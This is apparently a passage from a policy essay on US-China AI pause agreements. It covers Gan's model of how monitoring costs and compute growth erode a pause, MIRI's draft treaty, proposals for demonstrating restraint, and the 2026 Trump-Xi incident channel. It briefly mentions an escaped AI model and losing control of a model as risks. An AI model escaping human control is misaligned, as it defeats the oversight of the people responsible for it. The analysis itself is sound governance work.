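Gan calculates how the time to respond changes during an AI pause. In his scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to reach the level of a leader that had stopped. If both countries stop capability research and continue safety research, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing computers, doubling their compute every six months.

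A follower that waits a year before cheating therefore has four times its initial compute, and one that waits two years has 16 times. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two. Catch-up time falls more slowly than compute grows, partly because research speed grows only with the square root of compute, and partly because the follower makes much of its progress by learning what the leader already knows.

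The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. Gan asks how much monitoring this takes, and whether both countries would pay for it. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, 1 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If the other country does respond in time, both end up racing and the cheating country gets 1.

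If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* on average. Complying is at least as good when *q* is 32% or more. Gan assumes that monitoring produces a discovery at a rate of *m* per month, so the chance of one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32% then requires

*m* = 0.383 / *w*

Halving the time to respond doubles the monitoring the countries need. Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and neither will accept a reduction greater than 1.5, the amount by which cooperation beats racing. The last column of this table shows what remains of that 1.5 after subtracting 27 × *m*.

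| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Cost of monitoring | Gain left over racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain disappears at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating, even though neither has broken the agreement and the gap between them hasn't changed.

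Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 31.8, when a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before the pause's planned end at month 36. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. Cooperation ends at month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, or if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

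The two countries could also lengthen the agreement by requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research. If inspectors check that it does, cooperation is worth more to both and lasts until month 25.5. Gan treats the growth of compute as given, but a treaty could limit that too. If neither country added chips during the pause, the catch-up time would stay at 12 months. This would be expensive for the companies, which also want new chips to serve their customers.

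### What the dates depend on

The dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the monitoring cost himself and says that no evidence guides his values for survival and control. When he replaces the chosen risks with those from his model of AI development, cooperation works only between month 6.1 and month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart it, so the threat to restart does not deter the follower.

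A 32% chance of detection is also a low standard, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. By Gan's formula, a government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheater in time would have to give up about 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times the value it gets from cooperation. Officials who think the other side is reckless, or who disagree with Gan about its payoffs, are unlikely to accept 32%.

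Gan also assumes that the leader has lost once a cheating follower passes the level at which the leader stopped. In his simulation, however, the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced AI first, even if the follower cheats from the first day. How soon the follower passes the leader's level therefore matters mainly if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

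The model leaves out false alarms and later renegotiation. It includes the financial cost of monitoring but not the risk that inspectors will learn secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to agreement. Other omissions may make agreement look harder than it is, since countries that expect to renew a treaty many times have more to lose by cheating, and verification may get cheaper.

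Even so, I would expect the general pattern to survive different numbers: as computers accumulate, a country that has stopped can start again faster.

### Proposals for an AI treaty

The AI Futures Project's Plan A sets out a timetable for a joint pause. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training happens only in audited clusters, and research is open. The five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's main example allows. The two countries would have six years to build up inspection before the pause, which could make monitoring much cheaper, but open research would narrow the gap between them.

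In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping sooner, perhaps for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence built with current methods likely to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. An executive council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty and could change these limits.

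The draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At 40% of their top speed, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so small owners pose little danger. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take about a month. Inspectors would have to find such clusters before they were used, and the draft relies on supply records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find them.

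Better algorithms would let developers do more with the permitted compute, so the draft also restricts some research. These restrictions are the hardest part to verify, and inspectors would rely partly on interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues concede that under the treaty the United States would give up its lead, sensitive information might leak and industry would bear costs, and that the political will for it doesn't exist. They also think a pact between Washington and Beijing alone would last only a couple of years before another country caught up, so they propose imposing sanctions on countries that stay out and, if necessary, disrupting their projects.

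Neither plan explains why China would agree to stop while it is behind. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that makes it permanently second, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual one. Tighter chip controls would be one way to throttle Chinese AI.

Pressure of this kind works only if Beijing believes that agreeing would end it. The chip rule of November 2026 came with no offer to lift it in return for an agreement, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China can also restrict exports of rare earths and other minerals that American industry needs.

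If Salib and Goldstein are right about what China wants, a deal that let China draw level would be easier to sign but harder to keep. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the original cost. An agreement between near equals would therefore depend on cheaper monitoring.

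### Reassuring a rival without slowing down

A leading country might instead try to make its lead less frightening to rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use "restraint" to mean a promise by the United States not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI made that easy. The United States could keep this promise while developing AI at full speed. The aim is to discourage a rival from attacking first out of fear of what American AI will be able to do.

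The promise is hard to make believable. If AI made the United States vastly more powerful, penalties that seem large today might no longer matter to it. Its leaders could also be replaced, or could change their minds once they had the power.

Spending even $100 billion on a peaceful gesture would not prove Washington's good faith, because a government that secretly planned to dominate the world would also spend that much to avoid an early attack. A penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its promise is more convincing. Public commitments create such a penalty by putting the government's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary.

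Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker steps. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and push for closer oversight of secret weapons programmes. Regular talks would help a rival notice if American intentions changed.

Patell and Guest also offer more speculative ideas that go further. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that can fire only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest accept that the US government is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today. They think the smaller steps may still help, because a rival that is unsure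 whether AI can bring such dominance needs less reassurance than one that is certain.

This could make a pause easier to negotiate, since a follower has less reason to cheat if it doesn't expect the leader to destroy it. It doesn't reduce the chance of an accident or of losing control of a model.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their statements were almost identical, but the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent had proposed a notification system to the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend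 before the visit. In late September neither government had explained what counted as an incident, how the channel would work or which agencies would use it, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô's *Mỹ*.

Trump ruled out anything more than a safety channel, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most estimates, and said that a country in the lead doesn't open up its work to others. Before the summit, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, which commits China to very little.

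A channel for reporting AI incidents could stop one country from mistaking an escaped model for an attack, though it wouldn't limit anyone's AI. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the first test ban. In September 1971 they promised to notify each other of nuclear accidents, eight months before they signed the ABM Treaty. The earlier agreements didn't necessarily lead to the later ones. In both cases the two governments were already negotiating arms limits, whereas Washington and Beijing are not negotiating limits on AI.

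In November Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Shared tests would help with a later treaty, since inspectors from both sides would need to agree on what they were measuring. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Bessent planned to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi met on 19 November.

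At that meeting Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but gave no terms. The Straits Times reported a promise of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.
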